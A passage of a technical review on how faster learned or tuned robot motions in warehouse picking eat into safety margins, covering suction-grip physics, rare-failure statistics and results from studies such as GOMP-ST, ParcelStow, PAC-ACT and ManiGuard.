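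Learned motion tends towards the same limits. When Kiemel and Kröger trained a simulated arm to move its joints as fast as possible, the highest positions and velocities over 1,000 episodes were exactly the permitted maximum, and the average speed came within about 1% of the theoretical best. The arm broke no limits because the software enforced them and the simulated values were correct. Many learned speed policies will stop short of a true optimum, for instance because the largest multiplier available is too low or training stops early. This leaves some accidental margin, which better training would remove.

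### Force and stopping distance grow faster than speed

A robot can use up its margin long before it reaches the fastest possible motion. When the arm runs a path *k* times as fast, its acceleration, kinetic energy and braking distance all grow by a factor of *k*².

The table shows the results for an action chunk cut to 0.8 of its length, which makes *k* = 1.25, and for *k* = 1.5. The last two rows are examples. One uses the suction cup described earlier, which can bear about 15 newtons, and a half-kilogram item that the arm initially accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The other assumes a tool moving at 1 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, and brakes that slow the tool by 5 m/s every second.

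| Quantity | Taught speed | *k* = 1.25 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Speed | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Acceleration, kinetic energy, braking distance | 1 | 1.56 | 2.25 |
| Jerk | 1 | 1.95 | 3.38 |
| Load on the cup | 9.8 N | 12.6 N | 15.9 N |
| Stopping distance | 20 cm | 28 cm | 38 cm |

Increasing the speed to 1.25 times the original saves 20% of the time and uses about half of the cup's reserve. Increasing it to 1.5 times saves another 13% of the original time, but the item comes off. An engineer who sees no drops at 1.25 therefore can't assume that 1.5 is safe.

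Stopping distance grows a little more slowly than braking distance because the distance covered during the reaction time grows only by a factor of *k*. The table describes an unplanned stop, in which the brakes are no stronger than before, so the robot travels further. A planned stop at the end of a retimed motion covers the same distance as before but needs *k*² times the deceleration, which puts more load on the item and the joints instead of taking up more space around the robot.

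Gravity loads a joint at every speed, so the reserve is smaller than it may look. Suppose a joint has a torque limit of 100 newton-metres, needs 40 to hold the arm up, and uses 24 for the motion. At *k* = 1.5 the motion needs 54, and the total rises from 64 to 94. *FACTO* (2026) describes a planner that subtracts the worst-case gravity torque from the limit, lets the motion use only a set fraction of the remainder, and adjusts the duration to fit. With a fraction of 0.9, the motion could use up to 54 newton-metres, so the planner would accept it at *k* = 1.5 and slow anything faster.

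These powers of *k* hold only if the arm follows the same path. A controller that lags behind its commands may smooth out the peaks in acceleration, so the arm loses less grip margin, but it then cuts corners and passes closer to obstacles.

### Small tests miss rare failures

If each pick fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* picks in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 20 picks and a failure rate of 14%, that chance is about 5%, which is how the 14% bound given earlier for SpeedTuning's real-robot tests was calculated.

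An operator needs about 3/*p* picks without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below *p*. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that is about 300,000 picks, or more than 17 days of uninterrupted work at five seconds each. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 picks. If Amazon's Robin arms handle 6 million packages on a busy day, an event that happens once in 100,000 picks still happens 60 times that day. The acceptable rate for serious injuries is far lower, and no operator could demonstrate it by counting picks without failures.

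The same arithmetic limits what a robot can learn from experience. A 1-in-100,000 event has only a 2% chance of occurring in 2,000 training episodes. If it doesn't occur, its penalty has no effect on training, however large the engineer made it.

If an accident does occur during training, the penalty must be very large to change what the robot learns. Suppose the reward subtracts 1 point per second, and a faster motion saves half a second per pick but causes one accident in 100,000 picks. Training favours the faster motion unless the penalty for an accident exceeds 50,000 points. An engineer could set a penalty that large, but one accident would then outweigh the time saved over 100,000 picks, which would probably make training unstable.

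Choosing between settings adds a further error. To compare their method with uniform speed-ups on the real robot, Yuan and colleagues tested speeds at intervals of 0.25, with 20 episodes at each. This is a sensible way to draw a curve, but a poor way to choose a speed for a warehouse. A setting that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 trials without a failure (0.9²⁰). If an operator tests five such settings, the chance that at least one passes is about 48%, so an operator who adopts the fastest setting with no failures could easily end up with one that drops about one item in ten.

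More trials help, especially new ones run after a setting has been chosen. If the operator repeats the test on that setting alone, a setting that fails 10% of the time has only a 12% chance of passing again. Alternatively, requiring 44 trials without a failure for each setting would leave less than a 5% chance that any of the five passes despite failing that often. An automatic tuner may compare hundreds of settings, though, and would then need a stricter test.

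All these figures assume that failures are independent, which is optimistic. Real drops are likely to cluster around a worn cup, a new kind of bag or a badly printed label. Picking 300,000 rigid boxes without a drop therefore provides very little evidence about bags.

### The limit moves and the learned speed stays

A speed that was safe when the robot learned it can become unsafe even if it stays the same, and the best-documented reason is a change in payload. Shin and McKay pointed out in 1985 that an arm's true speed and acceleration limits vary with its position and with the mass and shape of its load. Sundaralingam and colleagues simulated an arm carrying 100 grams and then 800 grams between the same two places. With the heavier load, their planner shifted movement from one joint to another because the first would otherwise have exceeded its torque limit. A planner can make this adjustment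 if it receives the correct weight, but an arm that repeats a motion learned with the lighter item cannot.

The same analysis applies to cups, packaging and brakes, though the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose a cautious engineer's fixed setting puts a load of 10 newtons on the cup, which can hold 15, and a learned setting puts 14 newtons on it.

A worn lip now lets in air, and the pressure difference falls from 30 to 24 kPa. The cup can then bear only 12 newtons, so it drops the item at the learned setting but not at the fixed one. If new packaging instead makes the item 10% heavier than its database entry, the load rises to 15.4 newtons at the learned setting and 11 at the fixed one, and again only the learned setting fails. With both changes together, the fixed setting still holds the item, with a margin of 1 newton.

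Brake wear adds more to the braking distance at higher speeds. If wear reduces the deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s², a tool moving at 1 m/s needs 2.5 cm more to brake, and one moving at 1.5 m/s needs 5.6 cm more.

The learned speed stays the same because a trained network doesn't change unless someone retrains it, and its inputs may include nothing about the cup or the brakes. None of the speed-up studies described so far tracked a learned speed as such parts aged, so how quickly real margins disappear this way is unknown.

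Learning during service helps only partly, because the robot mostly adapts after it has failed. Suppose wear doubles the drop rate from 1% to 2%. Over 1,000 picks, the expected number of drops rises from 10 to 20, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 3 either way at the lower rate. The change takes hundreds of picks to become clear. If the event normally happens once in 100,000 picks, a doubling would take hundreds of thousands of picks to become clear.

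Continual learning could also remove margin by itself. After a technician fits new cups, the robot drops fewer items and training favours a higher speed. The cups then wear while the robot works at that speed, and it slows down only after it starts dropping items again.

### When learning restores margin

A robot that learns its speed can also end up with more margin than one on a fixed setting. One way is to move time from easy moments to risky ones. Suppose a two-second motion contains half a second in which the item could easily slip, and the operator wants the whole motion to take one second. Doubling the speed throughout quadruples the acceleration in the risky part. Leaving the risky part unchanged and tripling the speed of the rest also brings the total to one second. The easy part then has nine times its original acceleration, so this works only if that part has enough margin.

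SpeedTuning shows the pattern on a real robot. When the robot removed a tea bag from a cup, it ran at twice the taught speed while it grasped the swinging tag and at four times that speed while it threw the bag away. Slowing down for the grasp left more margin than a uniform speed with the same total time would have, but less than the demonstration had, because the grasp still involved about four times the acceleration.

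Fixed limits also leave too much margin in some places and too little in others. Shin and McKay estimated that an arm's true acceleration limits can vary by a factor of three or more. Where the true limit is three times the fixed one and acceleration limits the motion, using the full limit would cut the time by 42%.

An item-specific setting can use some of this surplus to protect the difficult items. In the earlier example, a fixed upward acceleration of 5 m/s² loaded the cup to almost its full 15 newtons with a 1 kg item, but to only 3 newtons with a 200-gram item. Suppose software limits every item to 80% of what the cup can bear, or 12 newtons. The heavy item has to slow to about 2.2 m/s², which leaves 3 newtons in reserve. The light one could accelerate at 20 m/s² and still load the cup with only 6 newtons. It would cover the same distance in half the time, while the heavy one would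 take about 1.5 times as long. If most items are light, the cell becomes faster and less likely to drop things, provided that the software has the right weights.

Learning can also correct for errors in the model. After finding that the planned motion broke the torque limits, Xiao and colleagues let reinforcement learning adjust the timing on the real arm. Whenever a measured torque exceeded its limit, the software ruled out that combination of position and speed and computed a new motion. On the straight path, the motion initially took 0.719 seconds, which was too fast, and slowed to 0.781 seconds over 55 runs. By then all measured torques were within their limits, and the motion was still 2.4% faster than the one planned from the model. On the curved path, learning took 8 runs and made the motion 4.2% faster than planned. The model had presumably underestimated the torque at some points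 and overestimated it at others.

So few runs were enough because each one produced a torque reading at every point on the path, including points where the torque came close to the limit. A count of successes and failures doesn't record near misses. The same approach could work for grip if the robot recorded vacuum pressure throughout each pick. However, the procedure stops as soon as no reading exceeds its limit, so it leaves no deliberate reserve for a change in friction or load.

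Engineers can build in a reserve by changing the objective. Wang and colleagues show that a planner can trade some time for smoothness or lower energy use, so that the motion no longer runs at its limits the whole way. However, Lee and colleagues warn that when an objective combines time and jerk, the same weighting can make the motion too slow on one path and too jerky on another. They prefer an explicit jerk limit.

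Learning is therefore most likely to restore margin when the robot can sense the risk, the failure is common enough to appear in training, and the optimisation target includes a safety reserve. Dropped boxes can meet all three conditions. Drops are frequent and fairly cheap, a pressure sensor can detect a weak seal, and engineers can cause drops on purpose, as in the work on GOMP-ST. Collisions with people can't be common in training, because nobody would let a robot learn from hundreds of them. Engineers have to set the limit that protects people through measurement and analysis before the robot starts to optimise its speed.

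## Holding on to the item at high acceleration

A suction cup holds an item because a pump lowers the pressure inside the cup, and the surrounding air then pushes the item against the cup's lip with a force *S*. The lip presses back with a force *N*, gravity pulls down, and friction at the lip is the only force that can drag the item sideways. If an item of mass *m* hangs below the cup and the arm accelerates it upward at *a*, then

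*N* = *S* − *m*(*g* + *a*)

where *g* is 9.8 m/s². The item detaches when *N* falls to zero. It slides when moving it sideways takes more force than friction can supply, which is at most μ*N*, with μ the friction coefficient. It tips when its centre of mass lags so far behind the moving cup that one side of the lip peels away. For a round cup of radius *r* and a centre of mass at a depth *h* below it, tipping starts at a sideways acceleration of *Nr*/(*mh*).

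The simplest acceleration limit covers only the item detaching from the cup. It is the suction force divided by the item's mass, *a* = *F*/*m*, which comes to 30 m/s² for a half-kilogram item on the 15-newton cup from the earlier examples. Gravity takes up 9.8 m/s² of that, leaving about 20 m/s² for an upward lift.

The limit on sideways acceleration is much lower. Pham and Pham measured a friction coefficient of 0.3 for their cup. At that value, the hanging item slides at about 6 m/s², or at about 3 m/s² if the arm is also accelerating it upward at 9.8 m/s². If the centre of mass is 10 cm below the cup, as in a tall box, the item tips at 2.5 m/s². So *a* = *F*/*m* can overestimate the acceleration limit by a factor of five or ten when the load pulls at an angle to the cup.

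Pham and Pham developed one set of constraints covering all these failures and added it to their planner. The robot then carried a 551-gram notebook along all 20 random paths without letting it slip or fall. When the planner applied only the joint limits, the notebook stayed in place on 4 of the 20. The added constraints lengthened the average move from 0.69 to 0.88 seconds.

That 0.19 seconds is small next to the rest of the cycle. In a separate bin-picking test, a full cycle averaged 4.29 seconds, including 2 seconds of waiting for the vacuum to build up and release. Pham and Pham note that these waits could be shorter. Shortening them might save more time than a faster swing, without weakening the grip during transport, as long as the seal still has time to form.

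They also replayed two of the planned moves at 120% and 140% of the original speed. The notebook stayed on the cup but slipped by nearly 1 cm and twisted by about 10 degrees. A log that records only whether an item arrived would show such a move as a success.

### Why a gripper with many cups fails early

Warehouse grippers often have several suction cups, and adding up the cups' forces can overstate how much the gripper will hold. In *Grasp Failure Constraints for Fast and Reliable Pick-and-Place*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2024) pulled a plate off a six-cup gripper with a force sensor under each cup. Together the cups could bear roughly 720 to 930 newtons, but the grip failed when the pull on any one cup, usually at the edge, exceeded about 155 newtons. That cup's load then shifted to its neighbours, which let go in turn.

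For example, if a tilted load puts a third of its pull on one edge cup, the gripper fails at 465 newtons, half the upper total. Lee and colleagues predict how the load divides by treating the cups as springs and computing the distribution that stores the least energy. They then limit the load on each cup.

An industrial arm with eight suction cups ran 14 moves from a real box-loading application, with and without the limit. It dropped the box on 3 moves without the limit and on none with it. Four moves took exactly as long as before because they had never come near the limit. The slowest move, one of the 3 on which the arm had dropped the box, went from 1.48 to 2.80 seconds.

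Pham and Pham's condition predicted none of the drops on this gripper. The condition is met if any division of forces among the contact points could hold the item. With eight cups, such a division nearly always exists, but the stiffness of the cups determines how the load is actually divided. The new model predicted 79% of the failures. These figures come from a team testing a rival method on its own hardware, though the physical explanation is convincing.

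The remaining errors came partly from wrong information about the boxes. The system usually estimated weight to within about 10%, but it estimated one 5.5 kg box at 8.8 kg and slowed down unnecessarily. Underestimating the weight would have reduced the grip margin. If the contents sit at the bottom of a box, its resistance to rotation can be up to four times the value the planner assumes.

### Learning the limit by dropping blocks

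Both of these models simplify the cup. *GOMP-ST*, the 2022 Berkeley study of suction transport, instead measures when real cups fail. Slow-motion video showed that the cups stretch for a while before the seal breaks, so failure depends on the motion over at least the last tenth of a second, not only on the acceleration at that instant.

The method has an offline part, in which the robot drops things, and a planner that uses the result:

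1. A four-cup gripper picks up a steel block of known mass and lifts it straight up, with the gripper at a chosen tilt. A pressure sensor in the vacuum line shows when the seal breaks.
2. Software varies the maximum acceleration and maximum jerk of the lift. It raises the jerk until the block falls, then lowers the jerk or raises the acceleration, so that it follows the boundary between holding and dropping instead of testing every combination. An overhead camera finds each fallen block so that the arm can try again.
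3. The software labels the sequence of accelerations just before each loss 1, and sequences that the grip survived 0. It adds artificial failures that are slightly more violent than the real ones, and artificial successes that are slightly gentler.
4. A neural network learns from these examples to turn six successive accelerations into a number *g* between 0 and 1.
5. The planner looks for the shortest motion that avoids obstacles, respects the joint limits and satisfies *g* ≤ d_safe at every step. The engineer chooses the threshold d_safe.

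To correct a motion that breaks the limit, the planner also needs the gradients of *g*, which measure how *g* changes with each acceleration. A neural network provides these automatically, which is one reason for using it here.

The robot made 2,367 training lifts, from which the software produced about 597,000 examples. Failures are heavily over-represented among these examples, so a *g* score of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of a drop. Tests are needed to find how many drops per thousand picks a given score corresponds to.

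In those tests, the robot made three transports over an obstacle, repeating each five times for every block and method. With a planner limited by *a* = *F*/*m*, it dropped the block in 55 of 60 trials. With a more careful formula, which accounts for tilt but treats the cups as rigid, it held the block in all 60 trials but was slow. With a version of the network that received only the latest acceleration instead of six, it dropped the block every time.

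| Block | Tilted-load formula | d_safe = 0.05 | d_safe = 0.50 | d_safe = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 kg | 15 of 15, 2.30 s | 15 of 15, 2.64 s | 15 of 15, 1.93 s | 0 of 15, 1.73 s |
| 1.5 kg | 15 of 15, 2.83 s | 15 of 15, 2.76 s | 15 of 15, 1.98 s | 10 of 15, 1.78 s |
| 1.6 kg (not in training) | 15 of 15, 2.83 s | 15 of 15, 2.80 s | 14 of 15, 1.81 s | 15 of 15, 1.78 s |
| 1.7 kg | 15 of 15, 4.46 s | 15 of 15, 2.43 s | 15 of 15, 1.86 s | 5 of 15, 1.79 s |

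At d_safe = 0.50, the robot dropped one block in 60 trials and took 16% to 58% less time than with the tilted-load formula. Much of the formula's safety margin was therefore unnecessary for these blocks, especially the heaviest.

### How sharp the edge is

With the 1.3 kg block, raising d_safe from 0.50 to 0.95 saves 0.2 seconds but turns 15 successes into 15 drops. If the two motions had the same shape, the faster one would need only about 25% more acceleration. An operator who nudged the threshold upward to cut the move time by 10% would see no decline in the success rate until most of the margin had gone.

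The table contains less evidence than 15 trials per cell would normally provide. All but one of the experiment's success rates, including those for methods not shown above, are 0, one third, two thirds or all of the trials. This would happen if each of the three transports either always held or always failed, in which case the five repetitions add little. Even if the trials were independent, 15 successes out of 15 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%, and one drop in 60 with a rate of up to nearly 8%. For comparison, Amazon's test cells missed about 2% of packages for all reasons combined.

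The 1.6 kg block, which the network had not seen in training, fell once at a d_safe of 0.50 and never at the supposedly riskier 0.95. The single drop could easily be chance, but it's harder to explain why the arm always held this block in a 1.78-second motion and always dropped the lighter 1.3 kg block in a 1.73-second one. The learned limit also let the arm move the 1.7 kg block faster than the 1.3 kg one at both 0.05 and 0.50, although a heavier block should need a gentler motion. The network's errors seem to vary with mass, so a given d_safe probably leaves a different margin for each item.

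Warehouse items vary more than the steel blocks, which were rigid, flat and airtight. According to *Performing efficient and safe deformable package transport operations using suction cups*, a paper published by Amazon, existing models don't adequately cover packages that bend and change curvature. *GOMP-ST* leaves friction and the position of the centre of mass to future work. An engineer could repeat the drop tests with bags and cartons, but each combination of cup and packaging may need its own boundary.

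### Contents that spill or break

An open container can spill even if it stays on the gripper. *GOMP-FIT*, the planner that *GOMP-ST* builds on, addresses this by limiting the angle between the container's axis and the combined pull of gravity and acceleration. The arm can then move fast if it tilts the container into the motion, as a waiter tilts a tray.

To test this, the researchers filled a glass with beads to the highest level that would not spill at a given tilt. To check whether slowing down would have been enough, they also gave planners without the tilt limit as much time as *GOMP-FIT* took. Those planners' motions still spilled between 37% and 100% of the beads, partly because the planners used the extra time for a longer path. Even so, capping speed alone is a poor way to protect an open container.

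For fragile goods, *GOMP-FIT* caps the total acceleration at a chosen value. With the cap set to twice gravity, a motion sensor on the gripper recorded 93% less acceleration above that value than with a planner that had neither this cap nor a jerk limit. The arm still exceeded the cap because it doesn't follow its plan exactly, so an engineer should set the cap below the acceleration at which the goods break.

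Some recent learning systems use fixed limits for the same purpose. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (2026), two grippers carry a plate, and software limits the plate's acceleration to 0.18 m/s² vertically and 0.85 m/s² horizontally to prevent spills. It also keeps the grippers from reopening until both have been at least 90% closed for 1.5 seconds. Such limits slow the robot, but anyone can read and check them.

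### Slowing down for the item in hand

A planner needs the item's properties before the arm moves, but other systems adjust the motion as the arm carries the item. Hitachi's method, which Nishi describes, takes the trajectory from an existing planner and modifies it in real time, using sensor data and a policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. On a test path not used in training, the arm kept its normal acceleration for lighter loads and slowed down for loads of 2.25 kg or more to limit the force on the item.

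That threshold applies to one path and one gripper. A sharper turn would put the same force on a lighter item, so the arm should start slowing at a lower weight. Nishi reports forces and transfer times but no drop counts, so it is hard to tell how much margin the policy leaves at 2.2 kg, just below the weight at which it starts slowing the arm.

Ocado's system predicts drops directly. According to the University of Toronto, Elsawah used production data on joint positions, suction pressure and the item's appearance, and treated the problem as survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to estimate how long patients remain free of some event. Here the event is a drop. A successful pick shows that the item held for at least as long as the pick lasted, so successes as well as failures help train the model.

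Working robots produce few failures. The data that Wang and colleagues used to train Amazon's item-picking model had about 11 successes for every failure, so they had to give the failures extra weight in training. A robot that already moves cautiously would produce even fewer drops during transport.

Elsawah's model uses the arm's past and planned motion to estimate how long the item will stay on. Model predictive control then chooses the fastest next stretch of motion that doesn't make a drop too likely. In simulation, the system cut drops by up to 50% at high speeds. On physical arms, it reduced the forces on items by a statistically significant amount (p < 0.01), but the university doesn't give the size of that reduction or a drop rate for the real arms. An Ocado developer says that Elsawah integrated the work into the company's product.

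Like any log of past picks, the production data contain little about speeds the arms haven't used, and those speeds offer the largest potential gains. *GOMP-ST* avoids this by collecting failures on purpose, though only for a few steel blocks.

A finger gripper can also squeeze harder when the arm accelerates. *Synchronized Online Friction Estimation and Adaptive Grasp Control for Robust Gentle Grasp* (2026) describes a controller that continuously estimates friction and adjusts the grip as the arm moves. The controller held a soft toy at speeds up to 3 m/s and accelerations up to 3 m/s². A suction cup can't grip harder once its pump has reached full vacuum, so the arm has to slow down.

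### Noticing a lost seal

No limit prevents every drop, and a robot that runs its commands in chunks may keep moving through the rest of a chunk after it drops the item. In *CLAP*, Zou, Xu and colleagues (2026) connected a pressure sensor costing a few dollars to the vacuum line of a small arm that stacks blocks. Their policy normally carries out 0.83 seconds of motion before planning again from a new image. If the sensor reports no seal for four readings in a row, or 0.13 seconds, the robot abandons the rest of the chunk and replans immediately. At 1.5 m/s, an arm would travel 20 cm in 0.13 seconds, compared with 1.25 m in 0.83 seconds.

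The full system succeeded in 58 of 60 trials, and a version without the early abort succeeded in 55. Zou and colleagues say that differences of this size indicate which version did better, but not by how much. Aborting can do harm, since the arm sometimes knocked over a block it had already placed when it was correcting a failed grasp.

The policy receives only a signal of whether the cup has a seal, and by the time that signal shows a lost seal, it is too late to save an item in mid-swing. Detecting a shrinking margin would take a finer reading, such as one that shows vacuum falling slowly over many picks. Zou and colleagues cite other recent work on predicting a cup's condition before it grasps. With such a prediction, an arm could lower its acceleration for a worn cup, but none of the systems above has been shown to do this.

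### When a drop is a safety matter

Most drops only cause a delay. A cardboard box that slips off at low speed over a conveyor has to be picked again and may need replacing. A drop is more serious if the item flies out of the cell, creates a hazard when it breaks, or requires a person to enter the cell to clean up.

A thrown item leaves at the speed of the tool. From a height of 1 m it stays in the air for about 0.45 seconds, so it lands 0.9 m away at 2 m/s and 1.8 m away at 4 m/s. *GOMP-ST* uses heavy blocks partly because they come off at lower accelerations and don't fly out of the workspace.

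Setting the acceleration for each item can let light items reach much higher speeds than heavy ones. If the same 15-newton cup accelerates an item sideways over half a metre, at the point where it just starts to slide, a 1 kg item reaches about 1.2 m/s and a 200-gram item 4.4 m/s. If both then come loose, the light item flies about 2 m, nearly four times as far as the heavy one, and carries more than twice the kinetic energy. Goods that look harmless because they are light may therefore need a separate speed cap.

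A protective stop can also throw an item. The constraint *g* ≤ d_safe applies only to the planned motion, not to a sudden halt that a safety device triggers partway through. The half-kilogram item in the first example starts to slide at a sideways acceleration of about 6 m/s², so a stop at 8 m/s² would throw it in the direction of travel. If the robot stopped because a person stepped into the area, the item might fly towards them. Gentler braking would keep the item on the cup but lengthen the stopping distance, so it is usually better to lower the speed or strengthen the grip before anyone comes near.

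The risk from a thrown item depends as much on its contents as on the throw. Amazon's item-picking scenes include glass bottles, detergent and tubs of washing capsules. Someone has to enter the cell to clean up broken glass or spilled detergent, and a punctured aerosol can may release flammable gas. A drop rate that is acceptable for T-shirts could be far too high for these items.

*GOMP-ST* leaves the choice of d_safe to the user and calls the best way to trade speed against reliability an open issue. Suppose drops only lose time, and a faster setting saves 0.2 seconds per pick. If each drop takes a five-second retry, the faster setting saves time overall as long as it causes fewer than 4 extra drops per 100 picks. If each drop stops the cell for five minutes while a technician clears it, the break-even point falls to 1 extra drop in 1,500 picks, a rate too low to detect in a test of 15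 or 60 trials.

That calculation works for clothing and cartons, where the person responsible for throughput can reasonably choose the threshold after enough test picks. It shouldn't determine the threshold for glass, chemicals or pressurised cans, because it leaves out the harm to people who might be hurt. For those goods, the person responsible for the cell's safety should set a maximum d_safe and a maximum speed, and the speed-tuning software should treat both as fixed. Items the system can't identify should get the strictest setting, even though this will slow down some harmless parcels.

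## What has been measured when robots speed up

On a working robot, the goods, the software and the pace tend to change together, so it's hard to tell how many failures come from speed. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) changed the speed alone in a simulated test called ParcelStow. A humanoid robot grips a 120-gram parcel with its fingers, turns it through 90 degrees, carries it 33 cm, and slides it into a receptacle with 10 mm of clearance on each side.

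Two controllers did the task. One was a scripted expert that followed fixed waypoints. The other was a policy trained on 297 of the expert's successful runs, at speeds from half to twice normal. Both started from the same 100 positions at each speed. Only the motions after the grasp, from lifting the parcel to releasing it and moving away, ran faster.

| Speed after the grasp | Full cycle | Expert successes | Learned policy successes |
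|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 14.1 s | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 1.5× | 11.5 s | 99 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| 2× | 10.2 s | 84 of 100 | 53 of 100 |
| 2.25× | 9.8 s | 80 of 100 | 36 of 100 |
| 2.5× | 9.4 s | 29 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 3× | 8.9 s | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The two controllers have similar success rates at normal speed. At twice that speed, their success rates differ by 31 percentage points, even though the learned policy had trained on runs that fast. So an operator who approves a learned policy because it matches a trusted program at one speed shouldn't extend that approval to other speeds.

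More training data greatly improved the policy's success rate at normal speed but barely changed it at twice the speed. With 50, 100 and 297 demonstrations, the policy succeeded 27%, 44% and 100% of the time at normal speed, and 46%, 44% and 53% of the time at twice the speed. An engineer who tested only at normal speed would not have seen that this weakness remained.

At half speed, the learned policy also succeeded less often than the expert, by 16 points. A slower robot hits more gently, so slowing down near a person is still sensible, but it may cause more failed placements.

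### Where the fast runs failed

The learned policy failed 47 times at twice the normal speed. In 35 of those runs the parcel ended up misaligned after insertion, and in 10 it jammed. One failure involved too much slip in the hand, and another was a timeout.

The arm's joints typically peaked at about 11% of their velocity limit. In a separate test, a shared controller took over after the grasp and moved the hand as the expert would have. It kept hold of every parcel the learned policy had gripped until insertion began. An alarm based on joint speed or a lost parcel would therefore have missed most of these failures. The robot instead lacked the accuracy needed to fit the parcel into the opening.

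The shared controller then completed the task 64 times after the learned policy's grasps and 95 times after the expert's. Small differences in how the parcel sits in the hand may matter more at higher speeds, but the test can't separate their effect from that of later events at the receptacle.

Checking for force closure at the moment of the grasp identified some failures in advance. A grasp has force closure if the finger contacts could resist a push from any direction. Across all policies and speeds, 414 grasps lacked it, and every one of those runs failed. Many grasps that passed the check also failed, so it could help a robot decide when to grip again, but not how fast to move.

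The expert's success rate fell abruptly, from 80% to 29%, when its speed rose from 2.25 to 2.5 times normal, a change that saves about a third of a second per cycle. The parcel's smallest tilt error before insertion rose from 8.9 to 10.3 degrees, just past the 10-degree tolerance. The median peak force on the receptacle rose by 160%, from 3.1 to 8.1 newtons. If force grew only with the square of speed, it would have risen by 23%. The extra force presumably came from parcels that no longer lined up with the opening.

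Tuning for throughput would still favour taking some of this risk. At normal speed, the learned policy completes about 255 parcels an hour and had no failures in its test. At 1.5 times normal speed, it completes about 285 an hour and fails 28 times. If a failure only wastes one cycle, the faster setting is 12% more productive.

These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to a warehouse, because the parcel was rigid, friction never changed, and the policy received exact positions instead of camera images. The loss also varied between networks. Two more copies of the policy, which differed only in their random starting values, fell from 70% to 36% and from 62% to 14% between normal and double speed. Diffusion Policy, a different type of policy, lost only 14 points. Figure's Sport Mode gives some support from real hardware, since its throughput fell beyond a certain speed-up, but Figure published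 no comparable breakdown of failures.

### Contact force and its causes

A robot can finish its task and still press too hard. In *PAC-ACT*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured contact force in another simulation, where an arm touches four regions of a rubber-and-metal part with a thin probe. They set a safety limit of 60 newtons, about the weight of 6 kg. The policies controlling the arm received camera images and joint angles but no force readings.

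All three imitation-trained policies exceeded the limit when they traced the inner edge of the rubber ring. One of them, ACT, is the same type of network as ParcelStow's learned policy. ACT's reported median peak force was 105 newtons, and its highest was 8,452 newtons. The highest peaks for the other two were 3,145 and 7,349 newtons.

Some of the published figures contradict each other. If ACT's median peak was 105 newtons, at least half of its runs must have gone above 60 newtons, but the same table gives 20%. For π0.5, a large vision-language-action model, the table gives a median peak of about 8 newtons but puts 88% of runs above 60. The highest peaks and the share of individual force readings above the limit, 4.6% for ACT, don't conflict in this way, so they are the better evidence until someone corrects the table.

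The most extreme value came when the arm reached a situation outside its training data and the policy pushed the probe into the rigid table. Speed doesn't seem to have been the cause. The peak is good evidence of a hard collision, but its size is doubtful as a prediction for a real arm because simulators simplify how materials deform.

Pang and colleagues then trained ACT further by reinforcement learning. The new reward penalised excessive force, abrupt actions and time, among other things. The highest peak force fell to 121 newtons, and the share of readings above 60 newtons fell to 0.1%. The average run time fell from 48.5 to 17.1 seconds, partly because the original policy often failed and ran until the time limit. In videos, the improved policy moved in larger steps between contacts and slowed near them.

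The arm became both faster and gentler, which doesn't fit a simple rule that more speed means more contact force. The force penalty probably explains much of this result, but Pang and colleagues didn't test the full reward with only that term removed. The penalty is also a soft constraint, and the improved policy still went above 60 newtons in 6% of runs, with a worst peak of twice the limit.

Real hardware can suffer the same kind of damage even when nobody tries to speed it up. *Models Matter* (Voigt and Haddadin, 2026) reports two years of tests on how real robot arms learn 22 insertion tasks with plugs, keys and connectors. Reinforcement learning without a built-in model of the physical contact repeatedly destroyed components. Reinforcement learning with more physical structure succeeded only 46% of the time on average, even with the better of two algorithms chosen for each task. Voigt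 and Haddadin's own structured method succeeded 100% of the time when given the target's position.

The successful reinforcement-learning runs were about as fast as the structured method, at roughly one insertion per second. Voigt and Haddadin attribute the broken parts to forces that were not precise or well directed enough. A speed limit alone probably would not have prevented the breakage, although a slower collision would have done less damage.

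### Successful runs that break a safety rule

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 200 household tasks that measure safety separately from success. Each task has a goal and a safety rule. For example, the robot may have to fetch an item from a crowded table without toppling anything, or close a jar before lifting it. In simulation, software checks the rule at every step but never intervenes, so a run can succeed or fail at the goal whether or not it breaks the rule.

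Peng and colleagues trained four policies on demonstrations that followed the rules. Depending on the policy, 6% to 21% of successful runs still broke a rule. Two of the policies had almost the same success rate, 32.0% and 31.8%, but broke rules in 23.8% and 17.5% of all runs.

A low violation rate can be just as misleading. Before this training, the policies followed the rules in 78% to 83% of runs, but in at least half of those runs the robot never touched any object involved in the task. When it did touch one, it broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time. Training made all three retested policies safer in the runs where they acted, but two of them acted so much more often that their overall violation rates rose.

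If a picking arm breaks a rule once in 1,000 picks and makes 600 picks an hour, a violation occurs every 100 minutes on average. At 900 picks an hour, one occurs every 67 minutes, even if each pick is as safe as before. An operator who tracks only violations per pick would miss the increase in violations per hour.

*ManiGuard* varies the colour of the target, the wording of the instruction, the position of the objects and the background, but not speed. ParcelStow varies speed but judges each run by whether the task succeeded. A useful acceptance test for a picking cell would combine the two approaches by checking explicit rules about drops, force and damage at every speed the software may choose.

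Companies rarely publish such detailed measurements. In May 2026 Figure livestreamed its humanoid robots sorting packages for about 40 hours. *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* (Jungco, 2026) gives a total of more than 50,000 packages, an average of about one every three seconds, with no reported failures.

Handling 50,000 packages without a failure would put the failure rate below about 6 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, if "failure" covered every mishandled package. But Figure's statements were about continuous operation, which a robot can maintain while occasionally dropping or crushing a parcel. Jungco points out that the run had no independent audit and that buyers still need safety data. The demonstration had no slower run for comparison, so it is evidence of endurance but not of the effects of speed.

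### Injuries in warehouses with robots

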